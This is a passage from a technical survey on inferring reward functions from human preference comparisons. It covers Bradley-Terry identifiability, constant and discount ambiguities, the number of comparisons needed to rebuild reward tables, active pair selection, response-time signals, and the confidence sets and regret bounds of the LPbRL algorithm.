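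- When a win paid 100 and a loss cost 1,000, it should have stayed safe. Noiseless labels failed in all ten grids and BTL labels succeeded in all ten.

The failure with noisy labels is easy to explain, because a BTL labeller will in practice never make a mistake when the win and the safe cell are 950 apart. The success is harder to attribute to error rates, because the outcomes in those grids were still about 50 or more apart, too far for any mistakes among 3,000 answers. The fitted reward may simply have ended up on the right side.

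The same problem can arise without chance. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can leave a task directly or make a two-step detour to the exit. Suppose the direct exit has a reward of −10. If each step of the detour has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each step has a reward of −6, the detour is worse, with a total of −12. A noiseless labeller who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases. A single comparison of the two complete routes would show which route is better.

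Comparing complete episodes doesn't help with the gamble, because each episode contains only one outcome. One could instead ask people to compare the choices, such as a coin toss between 11 and −10 against a certain 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that noiseless preferences between such lotteries over episodes determine the reward up to scale, its values on unreachable transitions, and potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. Their result applies the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which preferences between lotteries determine a utility up to scale and an added constant. Labels based on segment regret would also separate the two cases, because they depend on whether the action was a good decision, not on how it turned out.

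Another way to tell such rewards apart is to compare episodes that cannot happen. If an episode could contain a win followed by a loss, its undiscounted return would be 1 if a win is worth 11 and −1 if a win is worth 9. A noiseless labeller would rank it above the safe result in the first case and below it in the second. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards that depend on state and action rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions identically, then their returns differ only by a scale and a constant.

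Binary numbers show why this is plausible. Let γ = 0.5, give the worst step a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, and suppose some other step has an unknown reward m between them. Sequences of best and worst steps can produce every return from 0 to 2, so one of them must tie with the unknown step followed by worst steps forever. The rewards in that sequence are the binary digits of m. When γ is below 0.5, the possible returns have gaps and this argument fails.

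Most of these sequences cannot occur in a real environment. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped task, where the agent never returns to an earlier state and receives no reward after reaching a leaf. In such a task, of which the gamble is a very small example, two rewards can rank all the possible episodes identically but differ in the sizes of the gaps between them.

The same issue arises in language-model training when a developer has to choose one model for many prompts. One candidate might be slightly better on most prompts and another much better on a few. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm restricted to ordinal labels can always pick the most preferred model from those available, because the labels don't show how to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. The theorem assumes that a given pair always gets the same label, so repeating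 a comparison adds no information. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) also studies unlimited noiseless labels, and lets the algorithm request them during training. With true BTL noise, repeating the same comparison would reveal the size of the reward gap.

### Adding a constant to every step

Knox and colleagues give another example of the problem, one that noise does not fix. An agent in a grid world receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent receives +1 per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

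Like any added constant, this one cancels out when clips of equal length are compared, so we can't tell from such comparisons whether the agent should reach the goal or avoid it.

This is consistent with the theorem that BTL comparisons of fragments determine every possible reward, because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, while the clips in Knox and colleagues' argument all have the same number of steps. Given a four-step and a six-step route to the goal, and no discount, a labeller picks the shorter route 88% of the time if their reward is −1 per step, and the longer route 88% of the time if it is +1.

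Whole episodes reveal the change for the same reason, provided they can end at different times. Formally, terminal states have reward and potential 0, so potential shaping cannot add a constant to all the other steps.

If the task never ends, however, adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, giving every state a potential of −20 adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 to every step. All returns rise by 20, so neither the choices nor the best policy changes.

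| Task | Comparisons | Do choices reveal the shift? | Can the shift change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ends, with a discount | Whole episodes | No | No |
| Always lasts equally long | Whole episodes | No | No |
| Can end early | Clips with equal numbers of steps | No | Yes |
| Can end early | Episodes or clips with different numbers of steps | Yes | Yes |

The practical remedy is to include clips in which the task ends early and to set the reward after the end to zero. Knox and colleagues tested this on 1,812 human comparisons of a vehicle driving through a grid. When they left out the pairs with early endings, the policy learned from partial returns scored −12.7, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 matches random actions. When they included those pairs, they got a near-optimal policy from every part of the data, even after splitting it into five or ten parts. *Influencing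 Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also added pairs that help with constant shifts, and the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often in all of its datasets.

Assuming zero reward after an episode ends is an assumption about the labeller. Someone who expects a robot to go on to other useful work after finishing may see an early ending as worth more than zero. Other common fixes, such as normalising the rewards to a mean of zero or penalising large ones, also pick one constant out of the many that fit the data, and nothing in the data supports that choice. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force episodes to a fixed length to explain how this biases the learned policy.

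### The discount

Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor as given. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons of one-step clips could never reveal it, because discounting begins with the second step.

Suppose such comparisons show that a small prize is worth 1 and a large prize 2. An agent can have the small prize now or the large one three steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the large prize is worth 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46 now, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.7 it is worth 0.69, so the agent should take the small prize.

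Comparisons of two-step clips can reveal the discount factor γ if the same two steps, x and y, can occur in either order. A clip of x twice and a clip of y twice differ in discounted return by (1 + γ)(r(x) − r(y)), while x followed by y and y followed by x differ by (1 − γ)(r(x) − r(y)). The ratio of the two log-odds gives γ. For γ = 0.9, the second difference is only a nineteenth of the first.

Language reward models usually score each response as one step, so their training data contain no information about γ. This does not matter when nothing follows the response, because there is nothing to discount, but it becomes a problem if a developer uses the same scores to train a model on conversations with several turns. A person's choices may not fit any single γ. Knox and colleagues cite evidence from psychology and economics that people do not typically discount by a constant factor per step.

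### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity left by BTL comparisons of whole episodes is harmless to a developer who wants the best policy in the environment where people made the comparisons. Potential shaping with equal starting potentials lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, including the mediocre ones that training may produce. Unreachable transitions never occur, so their rewards make no difference. The ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons is not always harmless, as the gamble shows.

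A new environment can make unreachable transitions reachable. In the two-room example, if somebody locks the exit from A, an agent that enters must wait there forever. Under the original reward, entering A is then worth nothing, and the agent should go through B for a reward of 5. The altered reward still gives 9 for entering A. Consistent potential shaping would also give −1 for every step the agent waits in A, and these penalties would cancel the 9 exactly. But waiting in A was impossible when people made the comparisons, so their choices provide no information about the reward for waiting. If the reward network happens to output 0 for it, the agent will enter A and stay there.

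Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the reachable states are very different, there can be no guarantee, and the learned reward depends mostly on how the algorithm fills in what the data leave undetermined. Potential shaping alone would not cause this failure, because it preserves the best policy in any environment with the same discount, as long as the same potentials also apply to all the new transitions.

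Changes in probability are less of a problem for BTL comparisons of episodes than for some other data, such as data that depend on the reward only through Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected return after taking it. In the gamble with a win of 11, the risky action has a Q-value of 0.5. It would have the same Q-value if a win gave a reward of 1 and a loss gave 0. But if the chance of winning falls to one in ten, the gamble is worth −7.9 under the true reward and 0.1 under the substitute.

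Skalse and colleagues proved that such data leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities change. Their theorem does not apply to BTL comparisons of episodes, which determine the values of the win and the loss separately, relative to the safe result, so a learner could use them to recalculate the value of the gamble for any odds.

Changing the discount can also turn a harmless ambiguity into a harmful one. In the two-room example, the altered reward gives 9 on entering A instead of 10 on leaving it, and these are equivalent only because γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.4, the route through A returns 4 under the original reward and 9 under the altered one. The route through B returns 5 under both, so an agent trained on the altered reward will learn to go through A when it should go through B.

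The ambiguity matters most to someone who reads the reward to learn what people value. Both rewards for the two rooms explain the choices perfectly, but one suggests that people like to see the agent enter A and the other that they like to see it leave. Comparisons of fragments would settle which is right, but they would not help if the model's description of the situation omits something that affected the choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer travellers' preferences from their routes and activities, gives the example of a traveller who appears to prefer staying at home. The real reason may be childcare or inaccessible transport, and an analyst who leaves these out will record them as a preference for staying at home.

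## Rebuilding a reward table from a finite number of comparisons

Even if unlimited comparisons would identify a reward, doing so may take more comparisons than people will answer. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study query complexity, the number of comparisons a learner needs to recover a reward that predicts the labeller's preference between any two episodes. Most preference learning aims only for a good policy, which requires accurate rewards only in the situations that policy visits. Drago and colleagues want accurate rewards everywhere, so that the reward remains usable when the environment changes, and accept that this requires more comparisons.

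### Tables, query vectors and chains

The task has S states, A actions and H steps, and rewards are not discounted. Each step h has its own reward table r_h(s, a), which makes H × S × A unknown rewards. A four-step thermostat task with 20 temperatures and a two-way switch has 4 × 20 × 2 = 160.

The compatible reward set contains every reward function that gives the labeller's true probability of preference for every pair of episodes. If the labeller follows the BTL model, these reward functions differ only by a constant added to all the entries for a step, which cancels when two episodes are compared because every episode lasts H steps. The set is much larger if the labeller never errs, because it then contains every reward function that ranks the episodes in the same order.

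Potential shaping does not appear in this account because Drago and colleagues count any sequence of state-action pairs as an episode, including those the environment could never produce. In the two-room example, a labeller could compare "enter A, leave B" with "enter B, leave B". The first sequence returns 0 under the original reward and 9 under the altered one, while the second returns 5 under both, so the labeller's choice would show which reward is right.

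To turn comparisons into equations, we write each episode as a list of HSA zeros and ones, with a 1 for every table entry it uses. Subtracting one list from the other gives the query vector, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the difference in return. For the two thermostat runs (66, 69, 71, 70 and 66, 65, 67, 69, ignoring the switch), the vector has a 1 for 69 at step two, 71 at step three and 70 at step four, and a −1 for 65, 67 and 69 at the same steps. The shared 66 cancels, but the two 69s no longer cancel because they occur at different steps and so belong to different tables.

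The simplest query vector has a single 1 and a single −1. It comes from comparing two episodes that differ only in the state-action pair at one step, so the log-odds equal the difference between two entries of one table. A query chain connects all the entries for a step by comparing the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on.

### How many comparisons each kind of answer requires

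Suppose first that the labeller could report exact probabilities. Each step has SA unknown entries and one additive constant that doesn't matter, so the learner needs SA − 1 independent equations per step, or H(SA − 1) in all. A chain of comparisons for each step supplies exactly that many.

Noiseless answers give only an order, and the learner needs more of them. Only a direct comparison can order two entries that are neighbours in the true ranking, and the learner doesn't know beforehand which entries are neighbours. A learner who must fix its questions in advance therefore has to include every pair, which takes at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons. If it can instead choose each question after seeing the previous answers, it can skip comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. This is sorting, which takes on the order of HSA·log₂(SA) comparisons.

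| Answers | Comparisons needed | Thermostat task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | H(SA − 1) | 156 |
| Noiseless, questions chosen in advance | at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 3,120 |
| Noiseless, questions chosen adaptively | at least on the order of HSA·log₂(SA) | about 850 |
| Any kind, if the score is not a sum over steps | at least (SA)^H/2 | 1.28 million |

The two noiseless figures are minimums, because sorting each table does not determine how a gain at one step compares with a loss at another. If one episode is better at step two and the other is better at step three, the labeller's choice depends on which difference in reward is larger.

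Drago and colleagues also proved that leaving out a single noiseless question can cause the largest possible error. If one question is removed from a set in which every question is needed, then in some task the learner cannot tell which of two neighbouring episodes is better. One candidate reward gives almost everything to the first episode, and another gives almost everything to the second. They put the resulting error at R_max, the largest reward allowed, but their definition of error gives half of that. It measures the distance to the nearest compatible reward, and there is always a compatible table whose entries are all close to R_max/2. Their conclusion still holds, because R_max/2 is the largest error the definition permits.

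The last row of the table shows why Drago and colleagues assume that an episode's score is a sum over steps. If a labeller only cares whether the room was ever cold twice in a row, no table of per-step rewards can reproduce that rule in general. Without such a table, each of the (SA)^H episodes has its own score, and an episode that appears in no comparison could belong anywhere in the ranking. Each comparison covers two episodes, so even the four-step thermostat needs more than a million comparisons, and every extra step multiplies that number by 40. A more practical option is to fit a per-step reward anyway and accept some error. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for this and bounds how much worse the resulting policy can be.

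### Sampling error along a chain

Real labellers give choices instead of probabilities, so the learner has to estimate each probability by repeating the question. Take four entries of one table, r₁ to r₄, and suppose the learner collects 100 answers for each link of the chain.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ and r₂ | 0.73 | 0.995 | 0.225 |
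| r₂ and r₃ | 0.62 | 0.490 | 0.206 |
| r₃ and r₄ | 0.88 | 1.992 | 0.308 |

Setting r₄ to 0 and adding the differences from the bottom up gives r₃ = 1.99, r₂ = 2.48 and r₁ = 3.48. The learner can predict that r₁ would beat r₄ 97% of the time, although nobody compared them.

An observed share based on n answers has variance p(1 − p)/n. Near p, the log-odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the share, so their standard error is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of r₁ is √(0.225² + 0.206² + 0.308²) = 0.43. Half of that variance comes from the last link, where the answers were most lopsided.

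The same formula shows how many answers one link needs for a standard error of 0.1.

| Gap in reward | Share preferring the better one | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | about 510 |
| 3 | 95% | about 2,200 |
| 6 | 99.75% | about 40,500 |

A gap of 6 costs 80 times as much as a gap of 1, because almost all the information is in the rare upsets. With only 100 answers there is a 78% chance of no upset at all, and the estimated gap is then infinite. (Other analyses write κ for the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that can occur.)

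Drago and colleagues summarise a chain by V, the smallest p(1 − p) among its links, which is at most 1/4. Provided R_max is not too large, the number of answers that guarantees a total error below ε with probability 1 − δ is at most of order

S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²),

up to logarithmic factors. The fourth power arises because errors accumulate along the chain. Each link has to be accurate to about ε/(SA)^1.5, which takes (SA)³/ε² answers, and there are about SA links per step.

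The bound is loose for lopsided links. It grows as 1/V², while the standard error calculation implies 1/V. The difference arises because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which treats every observed share as if it came from tosses of a fair coin. Increasing the gap from 1 to 6 multiplies the bound by about 6,400 and the actual requirement by about 80.

### Finding a good chain

V depends on the order of the chain. If the learner had compared r₁ with r₄, r₄ with r₂, and r₂ with r₃, the widest gap would have been 3.48 and V would have been 0.03 instead of 0.11. The best chain links each entry to the one with the next-highest reward, but the learner doesn't know the rewards in advance.

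Drago and colleagues therefore start with all SA(SA − 1)/2 pairs for a step and eliminate the unpromising ones. Their algorithm, λ-SQE, repeats four operations:

1. Ask the labeller about every remaining pair once.
2. Update each pair's observed share and put a confidence interval around it. This gives an optimistic and a pessimistic value of p(1 − p).
3. Treat entries as points and pairs as lines between them. Delete lines from the lowest p(1 − p) upward, skipping any deletion that would disconnect the points. The lines that survive form the set whose worst link is as good as possible.
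4. Drop a pair for good if the best set containing it, judged optimistically, has a worse weakest link than the best set overall, judged pessimistically.

With exact values for the four entries above, step 3 would delete r₁–r₄ (0.03) and r₂–r₄ (0.07). It would keep r₃–r₄ (0.11), now the only connection to r₄, and delete r₁–r₃ (0.15), leaving the sorted chain.

The algorithm stops when only SA − 1 pairs are left, or when the optimistic and pessimistic values of V for the best set are within a factor of 1 + λ. Finding the best chain exactly (λ = 0) can take arbitrarily long if two chains are almost equally good. After the search, the learner collects more comparisons for the chosen links and solves the equations. With a suitable λ, the total number of comparisons is of the same order as if the learner had been given the best chain at the start.

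In simulations with three states, three actions, five steps and rewards up to 5, the search took an average of 191,250 rounds with λ = 0.1 and 4,560 with λ = 1, and the chains were almost equally good. Each round can include up to 36 comparisons per step, so even the quicker search would be impractical with human labellers. The simulations also suggest that learning a good policy takes far fewer answers than the worst-case analysis implies. When Drago and colleagues allowed a total error of 7.5 in the same kind of task, the policy trained on the recovered reward still scored 17.85, compared with 17.88 for the best policy.

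### Are near-ties really the best questions?

Drago and colleagues find that a labeller's clearest preferences are the least instructive, since a link takes the fewest comparisons when p is close to 1/2. They call this counterintuitive result a "potential drawback" of the BTL model.

Their conclusion depends on having to place every entry in the table. The sorted chain then has no more links than any other, so its small gaps don't add any. But if we need only the distance between two entries, each intermediate entry adds a link, and each link adds error. For two entries that are 6 apart, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,500 answers with a direct comparison, 8,600 with three links of 2, 18,300 with six links of 1, and 61,000 with twelve links of 0.5. The most efficient links have a gap of about 2.4, at which the better entry wins 92% of the time.

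People may also have trouble with close pairs. In a human study in *DAPPER* (2025), which compares the behaviour of robot policies, participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. *S-EPOA* (2024) reports that labels match the true returns less often as the gap shrinks, and warns that methods that seek "informative" pairs can make this worse. The BTL model predicts this decline, but it fails if people cannot see small differences at all. Suppose ten entries are spaced 0.4 apart and labellers answer at random whenever a gap is below 0.5. Every link in the sorted chain then has log-odds of 0, so the learner assigns all ten entries the same reward, even though the first and last are 3.6 apart.

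Wide gaps are subject to a different error, caused by random answers. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the learner doesn't allow for it, a gap of 6 is estimated as 2.9, while a gap of 1 is still estimated as 0.89. This is a reason to prefer pairs with moderate gaps. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume in their model of the labeller that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have too little in common, so their method constructs pairs a moderate distance apart. *SENIOR* (2025) goes further from near-ties and selects robot clips that have a lot of motion and are easy for people to tell apart.

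Comparing two table entries directly requires two episodes that agree at every other step. Such episodes may be impossible to produce, since a room, for example, cannot go from 69 degrees to 50 and back to 70 in consecutive steps. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that they assume episodes can be composed at will and ignore what it takes to produce them. Most pairs of realistic episodes differ in several entries at once, and some differences never appear in isolation. *CRED* (2026) partly addresses this by changing the environment as well as the behaviour. To produce behaviours worth comparing, it samples several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far and generates the best trajectory under each.

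### Choosing pairs by information gain

*CRED* picks the final pair by expected information gain, a standard criterion in Bayesian methods. These methods keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it after each answer. The information gain of a question is

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty if the reward were known),

with both terms measured in bits. Suppose half of the plausible rewards give τ1 a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%. The answer is a coin toss, worth 1 bit, but anyone who knew the reward would be nearly sure of it, with 0.29 bits of uncertainty left. The gain is 0.71 bits. If every plausible reward gives τ1 a 50% chance, the gain is zero, although this pair is the nearest of near-ties.

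This is consistent with Drago and colleagues. Early on, the learner doesn't know which episodes are better, and the useful questions are those on which plausible rewards differ strongly. Once the order is clear, the learner still has to measure the gaps precisely, and lopsided pairs are poorly suited to that.

Neural networks have so many parameters that keeping a distribution over all of them is impractical. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty along only 200 directions in parameter space. They update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method long used in robotics to estimate hidden quantities from noisy measurements. They tested this and four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 control tasks, with 60 questions per task and labels simulated from the BTL model. Information gain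 was the only criterion for choosing pairs that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. The other criteria included disagreement between models, which Christiano and colleagues had used.

Zhou and Biyik found these benefits on only some of their measures. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all five methods. None of the methods did well at predicting labels from a crowd of real people. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators.

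The best rule for choosing pairs also depends on the noise. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) developed rules for choosing which pairs of student essays teachers should compare to rank them. In their simulations, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, it was better to choose the pair whose answer was expected to separate the essays' estimated scores the most. Replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses had little effect at moderate noise. But the goal there was only a ranking. Random answers pull all the estimated gaps between scores toward zero without favouring either item, so they should do more damage when a learner needs the sizes of the gaps.

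*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds attention to its model of the labeller, weighting each feature of the reward separately for each question according to how much the person is expected to attend to it. Information gain then favours pairs of robot trajectories that differ in the features the robot is still uncertain about.

### Measuring strength without counting upsets

All of these methods infer the size of a gap from choices alone. The time a labeller takes to answer may be more direct evidence. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence drifts toward one option at a speed proportional to the gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. In this model, choices follow the BTL rule exactly. Response times add the most information when the gap is large, because the choices then barely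 change as the gap grows. Between a gap of 6 and a gap of 8, the share of correct answers rises only from 99.75% to 99.97%, but the average decision time falls by a quarter. Sawarni and colleagues proved that for rewards that are linear in known features, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if the learner uses only choices, and polynomially if it also uses times. They simulated the response times in their experiments, so the results do not show that real labellers behave this way.

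*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes only the weaker assumption that, within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, a faster answer tends to mean a stronger preference. It sorts each group from strongest to weakest preference, adds a dummy item with a gap of 0 at the end, and fits a reward whose predicted gaps reproduce the order. The probability that a comparison with predicted gap d comes next is e^d divided by the sum of the same expression over all items not yet placed. For a group of one, this is e^d/(e^d + 1) = σ(d), the ordinary BTL probability.

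On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched a standard BTL fit with 61% to 83% of the comparisons. On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between language-model responses, real response times were a poor signal of preference strength, perhaps because annotators were also filling in ratings and justifications during the timed period. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

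Agreement between annotators worked better, raising the score by 3.0 points and matching the standard fit with about 30% fewer pairs. But MultiPref has four annotations for each pair, so this signal is a rough choice frequency, and a developer who normally buys one label per pair would have to pay for three more. In small control experiments that used simulated returns as the signal, policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

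Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, ask for preference strength in a form that people may find easier. The labeller sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to tell apart, then states a preference only for that pair. Choosing the easier pair indicates which reward gap is larger, which is cardinal information, and spares people from judging the harder pair.

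## Confidence sets for end-of-episode comparisons: the LPbRL algorithm

Drago and colleagues count only the comparisons the learner requests. If the learner has to run two policies in the real environment to get each comparison, the bad episodes it produces also count against it. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) study this version of the problem in *Dueling RL*. In each round, the learner chooses two policies and runs one episode with each, and a labeller provides one bit of feedback by naming the better episode.

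The learner wants to keep its policy regret low over T rounds:

R_T = Σₜ [u(π\*) − ½(u(πₜ) + u(πₜ′))]

Here u(π) is the average score of policy π, π\* is the best policy, and πₜ and πₜ′ are the two policies the learner runs in round t. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. The algorithm, Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL), keeps a confidence set, a region of reward parameters that contains the true parameters with a stated probability. It runs only policies that could still be the best according to that set.

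### Scores from known features

Each trajectory τ has a feature vector φ(τ) of d numbers, which the learner can compute. The trajectory's score is a weighted sum of these features, u(τ) = w\*·φ(τ), and only the weights w\* are unknown. The labeller prefers τ1 to τ2 with probability σ(w\*·x), where x = φ(τ1) − φ(τ2).

For the thermostat, the features could be the number of comfortable steps and the number of times the heater switches on. Let the true weights be 1 and −0.5. An episode with three comfortable steps and two switches scores 2, and an episode with one comfortable step and no switches scores 1. The feature difference is (2, 2), the score gap is 1, and the labeller prefers the first episode 73% of the time.

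The score need not be a sum over steps. For the labeller who only cares whether the room was ever cold twice in a row, it is enough to add one feature that equals 1 if this happened and 0 otherwise. But someone has to think of that feature in advance, because LPbRL cannot discover it.

Features of this kind also mean the best action may depend on what happened earlier in the episode, so the learner has to consider policies with memory. The four-step thermostat has about 1.3 million possible histories. A policy picks on or off for each one, so there are roughly 2^1,300,000 policies.

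A policy's feature vector φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the episodes it produces, so its score u(π) = w\*·φ(π) is the mean score of those episodes. Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that one policy beats another as σ(u(π1) − u(π2)). This can differ from how often a labeller would prefer an episode from π1 to one from π2. Suppose every episode from a cautious policy scores 1, while episodes from a bold policy score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 2. By the definition, the bold policy wins with probability σ(1) = 0.73, but a labeller comparing one episode from each would prefer the bold policy's episode only 42% of the time.

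The definition doesn't affect the algorithm, because the labels come from actual episodes and regret is measured in average scores. It does matter for the paper's claim that the policy with the highest score also has the best chance of winning. The claim follows from the definition, but the example shows that it can be false for the preferences people would express.

### From answers to an ellipse

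At the start of a round, LPbRL fits weights to all earlier answers by maximum likelihood, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the length of w to keep the estimate finite. The fitted vector ŵ may still be longer than W, a limit on the length of w\* that the learner knows in advance. LPbRL then replaces ŵ with an allowed vector that makes similar predictions. To compare predictions, it uses

g(w) = Σₗ σ(w·xₗ) xₗ + λw

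Here xₗ is the feature difference in comparison l. Apart from the last term, g(w) is the total feature difference that w predicts for the comparisons the first episode wins. At ŵ, g equals the observed total. The projected estimate, w^L, is the vector of length at most W whose g is closest to g(ŵ). Finding it can be a hard, non-convex problem, so a search may get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020), whose analysis LPbRL draws on, points out that the projection is unnecessary when ŵ already has length at most W, and says this is usually the case in practice.

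The next ingredient is a matrix that records which feature differences the labeller has judged:

V = κλI + Σₗ xₗxₗᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and κ is a constant that depends on the largest possible gap in scores. For any vector v and matrix M, write ‖v‖_M for √(vᵀMv). The confidence set contains every w with

‖w − w^L‖_V ≤ 2κβ, where β = √λ W + √(ln(1/δ) + 2d ln(1 + tB/(κλd))).

B is the maximum length of a trajectory's feature vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains w\* in every round.

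With two features, the confidence set is an ellipse. The horizontal axis is the weight on comfort and the vertical axis is the weight on switching, so each point is a candidate pair of weights. Before any comparisons, the set is a circle. We assume κλ = 10 and ignore the slow growth of β.

- Thirty comparisons between episodes that differ by one comfortable step and nothing else raise the first diagonal entry of V from 10 to 40. This halves the width of the region and leaves its height unchanged, so the circle becomes a tall, narrow ellipse.
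- Suppose instead that in all thirty comparisons one episode has both an extra comfortable step and an extra switch. The answers then depend only on the sum of the two weights. The circle shrinks by a factor of 2.6 along the diagonal where both weights rise together. Along the other diagonal, where one weight rises as much as the other falls, it doesn't shrink at all.

The answers move the centre of the ellipse, while the feature differences determine its shape. Doubling a feature difference quadruples what it adds to V, and a pair of episodes with the same features adds nothing.

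### Where κ comes from

V gives a near-tie the same weight as a comparison whose outcome is almost certain, although the labeller's answer to the latter contains far less information. The constant κ compensates by treating every comparison as if it were the least informative one allowed. It is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope, over the allowed range of gaps.

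If every slope is at least 1/κ, two sets of weights that are far apart must make noticeably different predictions:

‖w − w′‖_V ≤ κ ‖g(w) − g(w′)‖_V⁻¹

β bounds the distance between g(ŵ) and g(w\*) that the labeller's noise and the penalty can cause. The projected estimate w^L was chosen from a set that includes w\*, so g(w^L) is no further from g(ŵ) than g(w\*) is. Therefore g(w^L) and g(w\*) are at most 2β apart, and w^L and w\* are at most 2κβ apart.

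When the largest gap is z, κ equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z), which grows exponentially with z. The table also gives a minimum number of comparisons before the ellipse becomes narrower than the range of weights the learner allowed at the start. This minimum drops most of β and assumes a 5% failure probability, with every comparison having the largest possible feature difference in the same direction.

| Largest gap | Upsets at that gap | κ | Comparisons needed |
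|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 | at least 270 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 | at least 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 | at least 58 million |

The largest gap is 2BW, since two feature vectors of length B can differ by as much as 2B. The formula for κ in *Dueling RL* allows for a difference of only B, which would halve the gap and make κ far too small.

### Choosing two policies

LPbRL next works out which policies could still be the best. Policy π survives if, for every rival π′,

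(φ(π) − φ(π′))·w^L + γ ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_V̄⁻¹ ≥ 0.

The first term is the estimated lead of π over π′. The second is the most that this lead could grow for any weights in the confidence set. The matrix V̄ resembles V but uses policies' average features, and γ is a slightly larger radius than 2κβ.

Suppose w^L = (1, −0.5) and a policy averages one comfortable step fewer than a rival, with the same amount of switching, so its estimated lead is −1. If γ = 6 and the entry of V̄ for comfort is 16, the allowance is 6/√16 = 1.5, which is more than the deficit of 1, and the policy is kept. Once that entry reaches 64, the allowance falls to 0.75 and the policy is removed. Judging each policy by the high end of its plausible performance is known as optimism. Methods for fixed datasets often use the low end instead, because they cannot collect more data to correct a mistake.

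LPbRL picks the two surviving policies whose difference is most uncertain, the pair with the largest ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_V̄⁻¹. If earlier comparisons were mostly about comfort, the ellipse is still long in the switching direction, so the learner will tend to pair a policy that switches often with one that switches rarely. It runs both, gets the label and adds the new feature differences to its matrices.

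This rule also limits regret. With high probability, the best policy is among the survivors, so its difference from either chosen policy is no more uncertain than the difference between the chosen two. The loss in a round is therefore at most a constant times the uncertainty of the chosen pair. A large loss requires a large uncertainty, and comparing such a pair shrinks the ellipse considerably, which cannot happen very often in d dimensions. The squared uncertainties of all the chosen pairs add up to at most 2d ln(1 + TB/d).

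### Observed and average features

The labeller judges the two episodes that happened, but regret depends on what the policies do on average. LPbRL therefore needs two matrices. V contains the feature differences between actual episodes and determines how accurate the weights are. V̄ contains the differences between the policies' average features, which the learner uses to compare policies.

Suppose one policy averages one more comfortable step than another, but the difference each round is equally likely to be 0 or 2. V̄ gains 1 each round, while V gains either 0 or 4, for an average of 2. In general, V gains at least as much as V̄ on average, because the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. But with bad luck, the two episodes could keep having the same number of comfortable steps. V would then fall behind V̄, and a learner that relied on V̄ would be overconfident.

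Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V̄ exceeds 2V by at most 84B²d ln((1 + 2T)/δ) in every direction. To account for this difference, they widen the radius by α = 20BW√(d ln(T(1 + 2T)/δ)). The printed algorithm uses the radius γ = 2κβ + α, but the proof that the best policy is not eliminated requires 4κβ + α. Using the larger radius throughout would double the κβ term in the regret bound.

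### The bound for known dynamics

Theorem 1 covers a learner that knows the transition probabilities of the environment and can therefore calculate each policy's average features. For δ ≤ 1/e and λ ≥ B/κ, its regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ (4κβ + 2α) √(2dT ln(1 + TB/(κd))).

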